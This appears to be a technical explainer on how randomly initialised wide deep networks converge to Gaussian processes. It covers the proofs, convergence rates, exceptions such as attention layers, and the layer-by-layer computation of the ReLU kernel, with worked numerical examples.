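# Gaussian-process limits of infinitely wide deep networks, and what they miss about trained networks that learn features

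## Networks, kernels and Gaussian processes: the background

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, and training means adjusting those numbers until the function fits a set of examples. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Statisticians also use it to fit examples, but with a single matrix formula instead of gradual adjustment. If the numbers in a network are drawn at random, the distribution of the function it computes approaches a Gaussian process as its layers get wider. Theorists like this limit because they can calculate with it, which they mostly cannot do with an ordinary deep network. But the result describes networks before training, not the trained networks that people use.

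### Networks and gradient descent

A fully connected network computes its output in layers. Each unit in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of all the numbers coming from the layer before, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ, the activation function. A common choice is the ReLU, φ(z) = max(0, z). The multipliers in the sums are the weights, the added constants are the biases, and together they make up the parameters. The width n is the number of units in a hidden layer, and the depth L is the number of hidden layers. Write zˡ(x) for the list of sums at layer l when the input is x. Then

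zˡ(x) = bˡ + Wˡ φ(zˡ⁻¹(x)),

where Wˡ is a table of weights and bˡ a list of biases. The first step is z⁰(x) = b⁰ + W⁰x, and the output is f(x) = zᴸ(x).

A small example network has one input x, two hidden ReLU units that compute φ(x − 1) and φ(1 − x), and output 0.5 + 3φ(x − 1) + 2φ(1 − x). At x = 2 the units give 1 and 0, so the output is 3.5. At x = 0 they give 0 and 1, so the output is 2.5. The graph is a lopsided V with its lowest point at x = 1. More units can add more kinks, and with enough of them a network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval as closely as one likes.

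Neural networks usually start training with randomly drawn parameters. Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, draw every bias from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ_b², and every weight from one with mean zero and variance σ_w²/n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit. Each unit sums n random terms, so without the division by n the variance of the sum would grow linearly with the width.

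A random draw of parameters gives a random function. It is usually better to think about the function than about the parameters, because different parameters can give the same function. For example, reordering the units of a hidden layer, along with their weights, can rearrange the parameters without changing the function.

Training needs a set of m examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ, and a loss, which is a number measuring how badly the network fits them. The loss here is half the sum of the squared errors, ½ Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Gradient descent works out the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter and moves every parameter a little way downhill:

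new parameter = old parameter − η × slope.

The number η is the learning rate. In the simple model f(x) = wx, with one example (x = 2, y = 6) and a starting weight w = 1, the prediction is 2, the error is −4, and the slope is −4 × 2 = −8. With η = 0.1, the weight moves to 1.8 and the error shrinks to −2.4. Each further step multiplies the error by the same factor, 1 − ηx² = 0.6, so it soon approaches zero. At η = 0.5 the factor is −1, and the error alternates between −4 and 4 forever. Above 0.5 the error grows at every step. A deep network is not linear in its weights, so the factor can change during training, and the size of that change matters for much of what follows.

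In *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, the statistician Radford Neal (2022) recalls that around 1990 people guarded against overfitting by keeping networks small, penalising large weights or stopping training early. Modern practice uses far larger networks and computes each gradient on a small batch of examples. Neal's slide ends with the question "But why does it work?", which the infinite-width limit is one attempt to answer.

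### Gaussian processes and kernels

The standard textbook, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), defines a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian (multivariate normal) distribution. For a random function f, the variables are its values, so f(x₁), …, f(xₘ) must be jointly Gaussian for any inputs x₁, …, xₘ. The definition therefore involves only finite lists of the function's values.

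Two things determine a Gaussian process completely. One is its mean at every input, which is zero in everything that follows. The other is the covariance between its values at every pair of inputs,

K(x, x') = E[f(x) f(x')].

This function K is the kernel, and it measures how similar two inputs are. When K(x, x') is large compared with the variances K(x, x) and K(x', x'), the values f(x) and f(x') tend to rise and fall together. K must be symmetric, and it must give every weighted sum of function values a nonnegative variance.

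The simplest example is a random straight line, f(x) = w₁ + w₂x, with w₁ and w₂ independent normal variables of variance 1. Its kernel is K(x, x') = 1 + xx'. The squared exponential kernel, K(x, x') = exp(−½|x − x'|²), is more flexible, and its random functions are smooth curves. It equals 1 when the inputs coincide, 0.61 when they are one unit apart and 0.01 when they are three units apart.

Both kernels are inner products of lists of features. For the line, the list is ψ(x) = (1, x), and K(x, x') = ψ(x)·ψ(x'). For the squared exponential kernel, the list is infinitely long. Choosing a kernel therefore amounts to choosing a list of features and doing linear regression on them, without having to write the list down.

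### Regression with one training point

Suppose we have one training input x₁, whose label y₁ equals f(x₁) plus independent normal noise of variance σ². What should we predict for f at a test input x*?

Under the Gaussian process, f(x*) and y₁ are jointly normal. Their covariance is K(x*, x₁), and the variance of y₁ is K(x₁, x₁) + σ². Now split f(x*) into a multiple of the label and a remainder, f(x*) = c·y₁ + r, with

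c = K(x*, x₁) / (K(x₁, x₁) + σ²).

This choice of c makes the covariance between r and y₁ zero, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. Knowing the label therefore doesn't change the distribution of r. The posterior mean, which is the average of f(x*) given the label, is c·y₁. The posterior variance is the variance of r, which is K(x*, x*) − K(x*, x₁)² / (K(x₁, x₁) + σ²).

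Put in numbers: a training input of 0, a label of 2, and noise variance 0.25.

| Test input | Squared exponential: mean | Squared exponential: variance | Random line: mean | Random line: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.20 | 1.60 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 9.20 |

At the training input, both kernels predict 1.6 rather than the observed 2, because part of the label may be noise. Away from that input, the squared exponential prediction returns to zero, while the random-line prediction stays at 1.6 at any distance, with rapidly growing uncertainty. The data are the same, so the difference comes from the kernel.

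With m training points the argument is the same and matrices replace the numbers. Let X stand for the training inputs and y for the column of labels. K(X, X) is the m-by-m table of kernel values between training inputs, K(x*, X) is the row of values between the test input and each of them, K(X, x*) is that row written as a column, and I is the identity matrix. Then

posterior mean = K(x*, X) (K(X, X) + σ²I)⁻¹ y,

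posterior variance = K(x*, x*) − K(x*, X) (K(X, X) + σ²I)⁻¹ K(X, x*).

The mean is also the prediction of kernel ridge regression, a non-probabilistic method that minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large coefficients, so people who say "kernel regression" don't always specify which of the two they mean. Computing the inverse is the most demanding step, and the number of operations grows as m³.

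### Features, and why a fixed kernel cannot adapt them

In a network, the features of an input x are the activations φ(zⱼ(x)) of the hidden units. The output layer does linear regression on the last hidden layer's features, much as a kernel method does on its list ψ. But gradient descent also changes the weights in earlier layers, which changes the features. Rasmussen and Williams note in a footnote to the chapter *Regression* of their textbook that models with adaptive features, such as multilayer networks, may seem a useful extension but are much harder to treat, except with infinitely many hidden units.

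Shuffling the units doesn't change what the network computes, so the values of single units are a poor description of what a layer has learned. A better description is a table of the similarities the layer assigns to pairs of inputs. The similarity between x and x' is the product of a unit's activations at x and x', averaged over the n units. In the two-unit network above, the activations are (1, 0) at x = 2 and (0, 1) at x = 0, so the similarity is 0. If training turned the second unit into φ(1 + x), the activations would become (1, 3) and (0, 1), and the similarity would be 1.5. For wide networks, feature learning means a change in this table that does not vanish as the width grows.

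A kernel fixed in advance cannot learn features from the labels. In the regression formula, the row K(x*, X)(K(X, X) + σ²I)⁻¹ holds one weight for each training example, and these weights depend only on the inputs. The formula uses the labels only in the last step, where it takes their weighted sum.

Suppose inputs have two coordinates and only the first affects the label. The squared exponential kernel, trained as before on the point (0, 0) with label 2, predicts 0.02 at (0, 3) instead of the correct 2, because the two points are three units apart. More training points correct this only by covering the second direction. The kernel's similarities stay fixed, however clearly the labels show that the second coordinate is irrelevant. A network can shrink the weights on the second coordinate, so that its hidden layers give (0, 0) and (0, 3) nearly the same activations.

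In practice, people let the labels influence the kernel a little by tuning a few constants in its formula. Rasmussen and Williams give the example of a robot arm, where the task is to predict a motor torque from 21 measurements of position, velocity and acceleration. They gave each measurement its own length-scale, which sets how quickly similarity falls off in that direction, and fitted these and two variances to part of the data. With these 23 constants tuned, the error was 0.011, on a scale where always guessing the average scores about 1 and linear regression scored 0.075.

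The kernels of infinitely wide networks have few hyperparameters. *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) lists the depth, the activation function, and the variances of the weights and biases. None of these can give one input coordinate more weight than another.

Neal noticed early on that hidden units become "individually of no importance" in the Gaussian limit, because the weight from each unit to the output shrinks to zero as units are added. If the network has several outputs, they become independent of one another even though they all read the same hidden layer, as Lee and colleagues also point out. Labels for one output therefore don't help predict another in the limiting model, which is strange for a method that is supposed to find representations many tasks can share. Neal's alternative was to draw the output weights from distributions with much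 heavier tails. Some individual units then keep a real influence at infinite width, and the data can shape them into "hidden features", but no practical matrix formula exists for the result.

### From one hidden layer to many

Neal (1994) first described the correspondence in a technical report, for networks with one hidden layer. Neal took a Bayesian view and was interested in the distribution over functions implied by a distribution over weights, which means little in itself. With normally distributed output weights, the distribution over functions tends to a Gaussian process as hidden units are added, by the central limit theorem. In *Computing with infinite networks* (1997), Williams called this an existence proof because it guaranteed a Gaussian process without supplying the kernel, and then derived the kernel in closed form for two kinds of hidden unit. This meant, "somewhat paradoxically",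 that an infinite network could be easier to compute with than a finite one. Williams also compared the two on a problem with a single input, where the finite network needed roughly hundreds of units to match the Gaussian process, though sometimes ten were enough. Neal had suggested that deeper networks would behave in the same way, but no one worked out the deep case until two decades later. Cho and Saul composed the relevant kernels layer by layer in 2009 without connecting them to Gaussian processes. Lee and colleagues made that connection in 2017, as did Matthews and colleagues in concurrent work published in 2018.

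All these results describe a network at initialisation. To make predictions from the limit, Lee and colleagues apply the regression formula, which in effect averages the outputs of all random networks, weighted by how well each fits the training data. Practitioners almost always train a single random network by gradient descent instead, and the central limit theorem does not guarantee that the two procedures produce the same function. Gradient descent has its own kernel, the neural tangent kernel, but this gives a simple formula only if it stays fixed at its initial value during training. Either way, the predictions for a trained network come from a kernel computed for an untrained one. This raises the questions of when that is justified at the widths and learning rates used in practice, and what the predictions get wrong when the network learns features.

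## Proofs that wide random networks become Gaussian processes

A kernel completely describes a random function only when that function is a Gaussian process, so everything that follows depends on a proof that wide networks become Gaussian processes. The proof takes a few lines for one hidden layer, but with more layers the obvious argument has a gap, and fixing it requires a closer look at what passes from one layer to the next.

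### One hidden layer

Take a network with one hidden layer of n units. Its i-th output at an input x is

fᵢ(x) = bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φ(zⱼ(x)),

with one term in the sum for each hidden unit. Every hidden unit has its own incoming and outgoing weights, so the n terms are independent and share the same distribution. Each has mean zero, because Wᵢⱼ does, and variance σ_w² E[φ(zⱼ(x))²]/n. As n grows, single terms become negligible but their total variance stays the same. The central limit theorem then makes the sum normal in the limit, and the bias is normal already.

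A Gaussian process also requires the outputs at different inputs to be jointly normal. For inputs x₁, …, xₘ, each hidden unit contributes a vector of m numbers instead of one number. These vectors are still independent, so the multivariate central limit theorem applies to their sum. The limiting covariance is K(x, x') = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(z(x)) φ(z(x'))], which is evaluated in the next section.

By the same theorem, two outputs f₁ and f₂ become independent even though they share their hidden units. Hidden unit j contributes W₁ⱼφ(zⱼ) to f₁ and W₂ⱼφ(zⱼ) to f₂. The weights are independent with mean zero, so the covariance of these terms is E[W₁ⱼ] E[W₂ⱼ] E[φ(zⱼ)²] = 0. The outputs are jointly normal in the limit, so zero covariance makes them independent.

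At finite width, the outputs are uncorrelated but still dependent, because when the hidden activations are large, both outputs tend to be far from zero. In *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, Hanin (2021) points out that Neal missed this in his thesis and inferred the outputs' independence from that of the weights alone.

The dependence between two outputs, f₁ and f₂, is easy to calculate for ReLU units with no biases, σ_w² = 2, and an input scaled so that each zⱼ has variance 1. For a fixed hidden layer, each output is normal with variance V = (2/n) Σⱼ φ(zⱼ)². Over random hidden layers, V has mean 1 and variance 5/n. The correlation between f₁² and f₂² is 5/(2n + 15), which is 0.14 for 10 hidden units, 0.02 for 100 and 0.002 for 1,000. The average of f₁⁴ is 3 + 15/n, compared with 3 for a standard normal variable.

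### Adding layers one at a time

Lee and colleagues extend the result to any depth by sending the hidden widths to infinity one at a time, starting with the first layer. When they reach a new layer, the sums in the previous layer are already exactly Gaussian processes, independent and with the same kernel. The activations computed from those sums are therefore independent too, so each sum in the new layer again has n independent terms and the same argument applies.

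In a real network all the widths are finite at once, so the units of the second hidden layer are dependent, just as f₁ and f₂ were. The ordinary central limit theorem doesn't cover sums of dependent terms. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, add that the speed at which one layer approaches its limit could affect the distribution in later layers. The order of limits can change the result even in a simple formula. For example, a/(a + b) tends to 1 if a goes to infinity before b does, but it stays at 1/2 if a and b remain equal as they grow.

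For normally distributed weights, Lee and colleagues also give a derivation that doesn't depend on the order of the limits. The full proofs for layers that grow together come from Matthews and colleagues and from Hanin.

### Growing all the layers together

One fact about finite networks makes the problem much simpler. Hold the activations of layer l−1 fixed, and draw normally distributed weights and biases for layer l. Each sum zˡᵢ(x) is then a fixed combination of normal variables, so it is exactly normal at any width. Its covariance between inputs x and x' is

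σ_b² + σ_w² S(x, x'), where S(x, x') = (1/n) Σⱼ φ(zⱼˡ⁻¹(x)) φ(zⱼˡ⁻¹(x')).

S is the similarity table of layer l−1. The distribution of layer l depends on layer l−1 only through S, and the units of layer l are independent given S.

When the whole network is drawn at random, S is random too, so a finite network is a mixture of Gaussian processes with different kernels. It approaches a single Gaussian process if S converges to a fixed table as the widths grow.

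Hanin proves by induction that it does. Consider any average over the units of a layer, A = (1/n) Σⱼ g(zⱼ), where g grows no faster than a polynomial. Its variance is

Var(A) = (1/n) Var(g(z₁)) + (1 − 1/n) Cov(g(z₁), g(z₂)).

The term with the factor 1/n vanishes as the layer widens, leaving the covariance between two units. The units are independent given the previous layer's S, so any covariance between them comes from the randomness of S. If that S converges to a constant, the covariance goes to zero, and every such average in this layer converges too. The layer's own similarity table S is one of these averages, so the same argument applies to the next layer. The induction starts at the first hidden layer, where the units are exactly independent.

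Matthews and colleagues had earlier proved the same limit differently. A list of outputs is jointly normal if every weighted sum of them is normal. Each such sum has one term Xⱼ for each unit of the last hidden layer. These terms are dependent but exchangeable, so reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Blum and colleagues had proved a central limit theorem for exchangeable terms in 1958. In the form needed here, the terms must be uncorrelated, their third moments must not grow too fast, and the average of X₁²X₂² must tend to the square of the limiting variance. Under the last condition, the squares of two terms become uncorrelated, as the squares of f₁ and f₂ did in the example. Most of the proof consists of checking this condition layer by layer.

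Their theorem allows the layer widths to grow at different rates, for example as n, n² and n³. It assumes normally distributed weights and a continuous activation function with |φ(u)| ≤ c + m|u| for some constants c and m, a bound that all the common activation functions satisfy.

Hanin's more general theorem allows activation functions that, like their derivatives, grow no faster than a polynomial, and weights from any distribution with mean zero, the right variance and finite higher moments. The proof starts with normally distributed weights and replaces them with the general ones, one hidden unit at a time. Both kinds of weight have the same mean and variance, so each replacement changes the average of a smooth function of the outputs by about n^(−3/2). All n replacements change it by about 1/√n, which goes to zero as n grows.

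The shape of the distribution still matters in two places. The first layer sums over the input coordinates, whose number stays fixed as the network widens, so the effects of individual weights don't average out and the limiting kernel depends on the distribution of the first-layer weights. The biases are more restrictive because each output has only one. If that bias has a fixed non-Gaussian distribution, the output can't become Gaussian at any width.

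### From finitely many inputs to whole functions

The central limit theorem deals with a network's outputs at finite lists of inputs, but a network is a function on infinitely many inputs. Convergence at every finite list does not guarantee that properties of the whole function, such as its maximum, also converge. For example, a random function on the interval from 0 to 1 could be zero except for a spike of height 1 and width 1/n at a random position. As n grows, the chance that the spike covers any input in a fixed finite list goes to zero, so the values there converge to zero. But the function's maximum is 1 for every n.

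Matthews and colleagues prove convergence for any countable list of inputs, which does not cover properties such as continuity and boundedness. Hanin's theorem covers the network as a random continuous function on any closed and bounded set of inputs. To get this, the proof also bounds how large and how steep the network's output can be. For any chosen probability below 1, a single bound holds with at least that probability at every width, which rules out arbitrarily steep spikes. The maximum output over the set therefore also converges in distribution. Regression does not need this stronger result, because the prediction formula uses only the training inputs and a finite number of test inputs.

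### Reused weights and Tensor Programs

The proofs described so far assume that each layer's weights are drawn independently of the other layers'. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, multiplies by the same random matrix W at every step. The result of each multiplication is used to compute the next vector that W multiplies, so that vector is not independent of W.

Greg Yang's Tensor Programs, a framework from a series of papers that began in 2019, deals with this for many architectures at once. Yang writes the network as a program with two kinds of instruction. One multiplies a vector by a random matrix, and the other applies a function coordinate by coordinate to one or more vectors. For each vector h in the program there is a single random variable Zʰ, which describes a typical coordinate of h when the width is very large. The rules for these variables are short:

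- If g = Wh and g' = W'h', then Z^g and Z^g' are jointly normal with mean zero. Their covariance is σ_w² E[Zʰ Zʰ'] if W and W' are the same matrix, and zero if they are different matrices.
- If h = φ(h¹, …, hᵏ), then Zʰ is φ applied to the variables of h¹, …, hᵏ.

Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025), in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, give a simplified statement of Yang's main theorem. For vectors h¹, …, hᵏ from the program and a function ψ that satisfies a mild growth condition, the average of ψ(h¹, …, hᵏ) over the n coordinates converges to E[ψ(Zʰ¹, …, Zʰᵏ)]. If ψ is the product of two activations, this average is an entry of the similarity table. Yang's theorem therefore shows that the table's entries converge for a whole class of programs, as Hanin's induction does for fully connected networks.

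Reusing the weight matrix W does not prevent the Gaussian limit, for a reason similar to the one above. In *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs*, Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026) show that the product of W with a new vector is still normally distributed, given the results already computed. Its mean and covariance depend on those results only through similarity tables, which converge as the width grows.

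Anyone who can write a network's computation with these two instructions can read off its limiting kernel. This covers fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. This form of the theorem applies only at initialisation, because it assumes that all the matrices are random and untrained.

### How fast the distributions converge

None of these theorems establishes how wide a network must be for its distribution to be close to Gaussian. That requires a distance between the two distributions. Most recent results use a Wasserstein distance, which is defined by pairing random draws of the network with draws from the Gaussian process. W₁ is the smallest average gap that any such pairing can achieve, and W₂ is the smallest root-mean-square gap, which is at least as large. Some papers instead use the convex distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two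 distributions give to the same convex set.

Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026) compare the known rates in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*. For normally distributed weights, these include those proved by Trevisan (2023), Basteri and Trevisan (2024), Favaro and colleagues (2025), and Celli and Peccati (2025). *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Ross, 2026) and *Wide neural networks with general weights* (Celli, 2026) treat other weight distributions, which are harder. The table below assumes a fixed number L of hidden layers, widths proportional to n, and a fixed finite set of inputs.

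| Theorem | Weights | Distance | Error at most of order | Condition on the limiting covariance matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basteri and Trevisan | normal | W₂ | 1/√n | none |
| Trevisan | normal | Wasserstein | 1/n | invertible |
| Celli and Peccati | normal | W₂ | 1/n | invertible |
| Favaro and colleagues | normal | convex | 1/√n | invertible |
| Agazzi and colleagues | normal, reuse allowed | Wasserstein | 1/√n | none |
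| Celli | general | convex | 1/√n | yes, and one on the slope of φ |
| Balasubramanian and Ross | general | W₁ | just above n^(−1/6ᴸ) | none |

The mixture helps explain the faster rate of 1/n. The similarity table S fluctuates by about 1/√n around its limit, but errors above and below the limit are about equally frequent and largely cancel in the mixture. The remaining error is of the order of the variance of S, which is 1/n. The ReLU example shows this in the fourth moment, 3 + 15/n. According to Wiederhold and colleagues, a lower bound by Favaro and colleagues for a single input is also of order 1/n, so no general theorem can give a faster rate.

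Balasubramanian and Ross's bound shrinks very slowly with width. With two hidden layers the exponent is about 1/36, so going from one unit per layer to a million shrinks the bound by only about a third. The slow rate is probably a weakness of the proof. They suggest that the best rate is presumably 1/√n, and they attribute most of the gap to a smoothing step that the proof repeats at every layer. An advantage of their bound is that it doesn't involve the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which can make other bounds very large.

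Deeper networks converge more slowly, however. In the ReLU example, a network with L hidden layers of n units has a fourth moment of 3(1 + 5/n)ᴸ. With 100 units per layer, this is 3.15 for one hidden layer, 4.9 for ten and 8.0 for twenty. Celli proves an error of order L/n for normal weights, ReLU units and a single input, with suitable variances. For general weights, Celli's theorem allows depth to grow only like the cube root of log₂ n, which is below 3 even at a width of one million. If depth grows in proportion to width, the limit is no longer Gaussian.

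Matthews and colleagues measured how depth affects convergence to the Gaussian process. They passed 10 random inputs through 2,000 random ReLU networks and compared the outputs with 2,000 draws from the limiting Gaussian process. The outputs became more like the draws as the networks widened, but more slowly for deeper networks.

Wiederhold and colleagues examine how the W₂ bound of Basteri and Trevisan depends on the number of inputs, m. For one hidden layer of width n, they find that the bound grows like √(m/n) if the nonzero eigenvalues of the kernel matrix are all at least proportional to m. With 50,000 training images, the bound would be useful only for layers much wider than 50,000 units. Most of this growth comes from summing errors over more inputs, while the error per input stays at 1/√n. However, they verify the eigenvalue condition only for polynomial activation functions, and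 it fails for any kernel whose matrix is always invertible. Without this condition, their analysis doesn't guarantee that the bound stays useful as inputs are added.

Bounds for whole functions avoid this dependence on m, but they have slower rates or cover fewer networks. Favaro and colleagues prove a rate of n^(−1/8) for smooth activation functions at any depth, in a distance that also compares derivatives. An earlier theorem by Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023) covers Lipschitz activation functions (those with bounded slope) and inputs on a sphere in d dimensions. For one hidden layer, the exponent in its rate is just under 1/(8d − 2), which is 1/78 for d = 10. Wiederhold and colleagues reach 1/√n on any closed and bounded set, but only for one hidden layer and polynomial activation functions. The known guarantees for ReLU networks of realistic depth are therefore much weaker for whole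 functions than for a few inputs.

### When the limit is not a Gaussian process

The central limit theorem requires terms with finite variance, and heavy-tailed output weights like Neal's can violate this condition. For example, the average of n independent Cauchy variables has the same Cauchy distribution as one of them. Balasubramanian and Ross cite several studies of networks with such weights, whose outputs can converge to stable processes instead of Gaussian ones. An activation function can also produce terms with infinite variance. Matthews and colleagues construct one that turns a normal variable into a Cauchy variable, although no one would use it in practice.

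Weights can also have finite variance but depend on each other. Balasubramanian and Ross describe a variant in which all of a unit's outgoing weights share a random variance. The limit can then be a mixture of Gaussian processes.

A narrow layer also makes the output a mixture of Gaussians. Suppose one hidden layer keeps k units while all the others become infinitely wide. Its similarity table averages over only k units, so it stays random. The output is Gaussian when that table is held fixed, but not over random draws of the whole network. In the ReLU example the fourth moment is 3 + 15/k, which is 6 for k = 5, and widening the other layers doesn't reduce it. There is also a 1/32 probability that all five units are off at a given input, making the output exactly zero. Under a Gaussian process with positive variance, an output of exactly zero has probability zero. Matthews and colleagues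 note that deep Gaussian processes, which feed one Gaussian process into another, typically have narrow intermediate layers and so are not close to ordinary Gaussian processes.

The most important exception in practice is attention, the operation that transformers use to combine information from different positions in a sequence. For positions i and j with vectors xⁱ and xʲ, an attention layer computes a score

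pᵢⱼ = (W^Q xⁱ)·(W^K xʲ) / √n.

The layer uses the softmax function to turn the scores for position i into positive weights that sum to one. It applies another random transformation to each vector to produce a value, and the output at position i is the weighted average of these values. A layer usually does this in several parallel heads and adds up the results.

The inner product in an attention score has n terms with mean zero, so its typical size is √n. Dividing by √n keeps the variance of the score constant. The scores therefore stay random at infinite width, and each head has only a few of them, however wide the layer is. Sakai and colleagues prove that the scores converge to normal variables that are independent of the values. The output is Gaussian when the scores are held fixed, but its variance depends on them. With one head, four positions, and uncorrelated values of variance 1, the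 output variance is the sum of the four squared attention weights, which ranges from 1/4 when the weights are equal to nearly 1 when one position gets almost all the weight. Averaging over the random scores gives a distribution with heavier tails than a normal one.

Earlier theorists avoided this in two ways. Yang divided the scores by n instead of √n, as do Agazzi and colleagues in their convergence bounds. All the scores then go to zero and the attention weights become equal, so the limiting layer averages the positions equally, regardless of their similarity. Hron and colleagues (2020) kept √n but let the number of heads go to infinity, which averages out the randomness. Sakai and colleagues report that real models have between 1 and 128 heads, and GPT-3 has 96. A Gaussian process kernel for a transformer therefore describes an architecture with nonstandard scaling or infinitely many heads.

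Sakai and colleagues also simulated a layer with two heads and four positions, at widths from 16 to 1,024. The output distribution moved steadily closer to their non-Gaussian limit as the width grew. Their formula stayed accurate when they fixed each head's size at 64 and added heads as the layer widened, which is closer to how engineers build transformers. Their theorem covers a single attention layer at initialisation, and they leave stacked attention layers and training as open problems.

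## Calculating the kernel layer by layer

The convergence proofs also give a way to compute the limiting covariance. A layer's covariance is σ_b² + σ_w² S, where S is the similarity table of the previous layer. As the network widens, S approaches an average over Gaussian variables. Computing this average layer by layer gives the kernel of the neural-network Gaussian process (NNGP), the process that a random network converges to. For ReLU units, the average can be computed on a pocket calculator.

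### The recursion

The first sums in the network are z⁰(x) = b⁰ + W⁰x. If the inputs have d coordinates, each weight has variance σ_w²/d. Take one unit's sum at x, multiply it by the same unit's sum at x', and average over random draws of the parameters. The weights are independent with mean zero, so products of two different weights average to zero and only the squares remain:

K⁰(x, x') = σ_b² + σ_w² (x·x')/d.

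For every later layer, putting the limit of S into σ_b² + σ_w² S gives

Kˡ(x, x') = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(u) φ(v)].

Here u and v are a unit's sums for inputs x and x' in layer l−1. In the limit they are jointly normal with mean zero, variances Kˡ⁻¹(x, x) and Kˡ⁻¹(x', x'), and covariance Kˡ⁻¹(x, x'). After L steps, the recursion gives the covariance of the network's output.

Two variances and a covariance completely describe a pair of jointly normal variables with mean zero. Each step therefore needs only these three numbers for a pair of inputs, however many coordinates the inputs have. The calculation for one pair doesn't depend on the other training examples, so a computer can fill in the kernel matrix one entry at a time.

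The kernel of a fully connected network depends on the inputs only through x·x, x'·x' and x·x'. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way changes none of these products, so the kernel gives the same predictions for the shuffled images as for the originals.

Many modern networks have residual connections, which add an earlier layer's sums to a later layer's. Bahri and colleagues show that these connections just add a multiple of Kˡ⁻¹(x, x') to the right-hand side of the recursion.

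### ReLU and other activation functions

For ReLU units, E[φ(u)φ(v)] has an exact formula, which Cho and Saul published in 2009. Suppose first that u and v have variance 1, and let θ be the angle whose cosine is their correlation. We can then picture u and v as the projections of a random point in the plane onto two unit vectors at angle θ. The point has two independent standard normal coordinates, so its direction ω is uniform and its squared length averages 2. Both projections are positive only when ω lies within a right angle of both vectors, which leaves an arc of π − θ radians. Integrating over that arc gives

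E[φ(u)φ(v)] = 2 × (1/2π) ∫ cos ω cos(ω − θ) dω = (1/2π) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ).

Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so other variances only add a factor. The recursion becomes

Kˡ(x, x') = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2π) √(Kˡ⁻¹(x, x) Kˡ⁻¹(x', x')) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ),

where θ = arccos(Kˡ⁻¹(x, x') / √(Kˡ⁻¹(x, x) Kˡ⁻¹(x', x'))). This is the arc-cosine kernel. When x and x' are the same input, θ = 0 and the formula reduces to Kˡ(x, x) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2) Kˡ⁻¹(x, x). The factor of one half appears because ReLU sets the negative half of a symmetric distribution to zero.

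Williams's formula from 1997 covers the error function, an S-shaped activation similar to tanh. Most other activation functions, including tanh itself, need numerical integration. The obvious method is to lay a grid over the possible values of u and v and add up φ(u)φ(v), weighted by the normal density. Computing a separate sum for every pair of inputs at every layer takes a great deal of computation, since 50,000 training images form 1.25 billion pairs.

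Lee and colleagues avoid most of this work by rescaling all inputs to the same length. All inputs then have the same variance at any given layer, so the average depends only on that variance and the correlation. They compute the average once for a grid of variances and correlations, then interpolate for each pair of inputs. A grid with 500 values of each would have 250,000 points, and the same grid works for every layer. For ReLU, the results closely match the exact formula. Computing the kernel this way usually takes less time than solving the regression equations afterwards.

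### Following two inputs through the layers

Take a ReLU network with σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0, and two inputs of equal length at right angles, x = (1, 0) and x' = (0, 1). Then d = 2, so K⁰(x, x) = 2 × 1/2 = 1 and K⁰(x, x') = 0. The variance stays at 1 in every layer because σ_w²/2 = 1. The kernel value K(x, x') is therefore also the correlation c between the two outputs, and each layer changes it to

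new c = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π, with θ = arccos c.

| Layer | c before | θ | sin θ | (π − θ) cos θ | c after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.571 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 2 | 0.318 | 1.247 | 0.948 | 0.603 | 0.494 |
| 3 | 0.494 | 1.054 | 0.870 | 1.030 | 0.605 |

In the second row, for example, (0.948 + 0.603)/π = 0.494. The correlation reaches 0.87 after 10 layers, 0.988 after 50 and 0.996 after 100.

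To find how fast it approaches 1, write e = 1 − c. One layer reduces e by (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π, which is about θ³/(3π) when θ is small. In that case e is also about θ²/2, so the reduction is about 2√2 e^(3/2)/(3π). It follows that 1/√e grows by about √2/(3π) = 0.15 at every layer. After many layers 1/√e is therefore close to √2 l/(3π), which means that

1 − c ≈ 9π²/(2l²).

Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2018), in *On the Selection of Initialization and Activation Function for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that this holds for any pair of inputs. At layer 100 the approximation gives 0.0044, while the recursion gives 0.0036. They also point out that a very deep random ReLU network computes little more than a random constant times the length of its input, because the variance of the output is proportional to the squared length of the input and all the correlations are close to 1.

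This makes regression difficult. Suppose our two inputs have labels 1 and −1, and the noise variance is 0.01. The predicted value at the first input is then (1 − c)/(1 − c + 0.01). With the three-layer kernel this is 0.98, close to the label. With the 100-layer kernel it is only 0.26, because that kernel makes the function values at the two inputs almost equal, so regression treats most of the difference between their labels as noise.

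### Order, chaos and the critical line

For ReLU, the correlations approach 1 whatever the variances of the weights and biases, but for tanh, whose values lie between −1 and 1, the value they approach depends on those variances. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues worked this out in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016), a year before Lee and colleagues connected the same recursion to Gaussian processes.

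In a tanh network, each layer changes the variance q of a single input's sums to σ_w² E[tanh²(√q z)] + σ_b², where z is a standard normal variable. The variance settles at a fixed value q*, often within four layers. If q* is positive, it is the same for every input, so a deep tanh kernel contains almost no information about an input's length.

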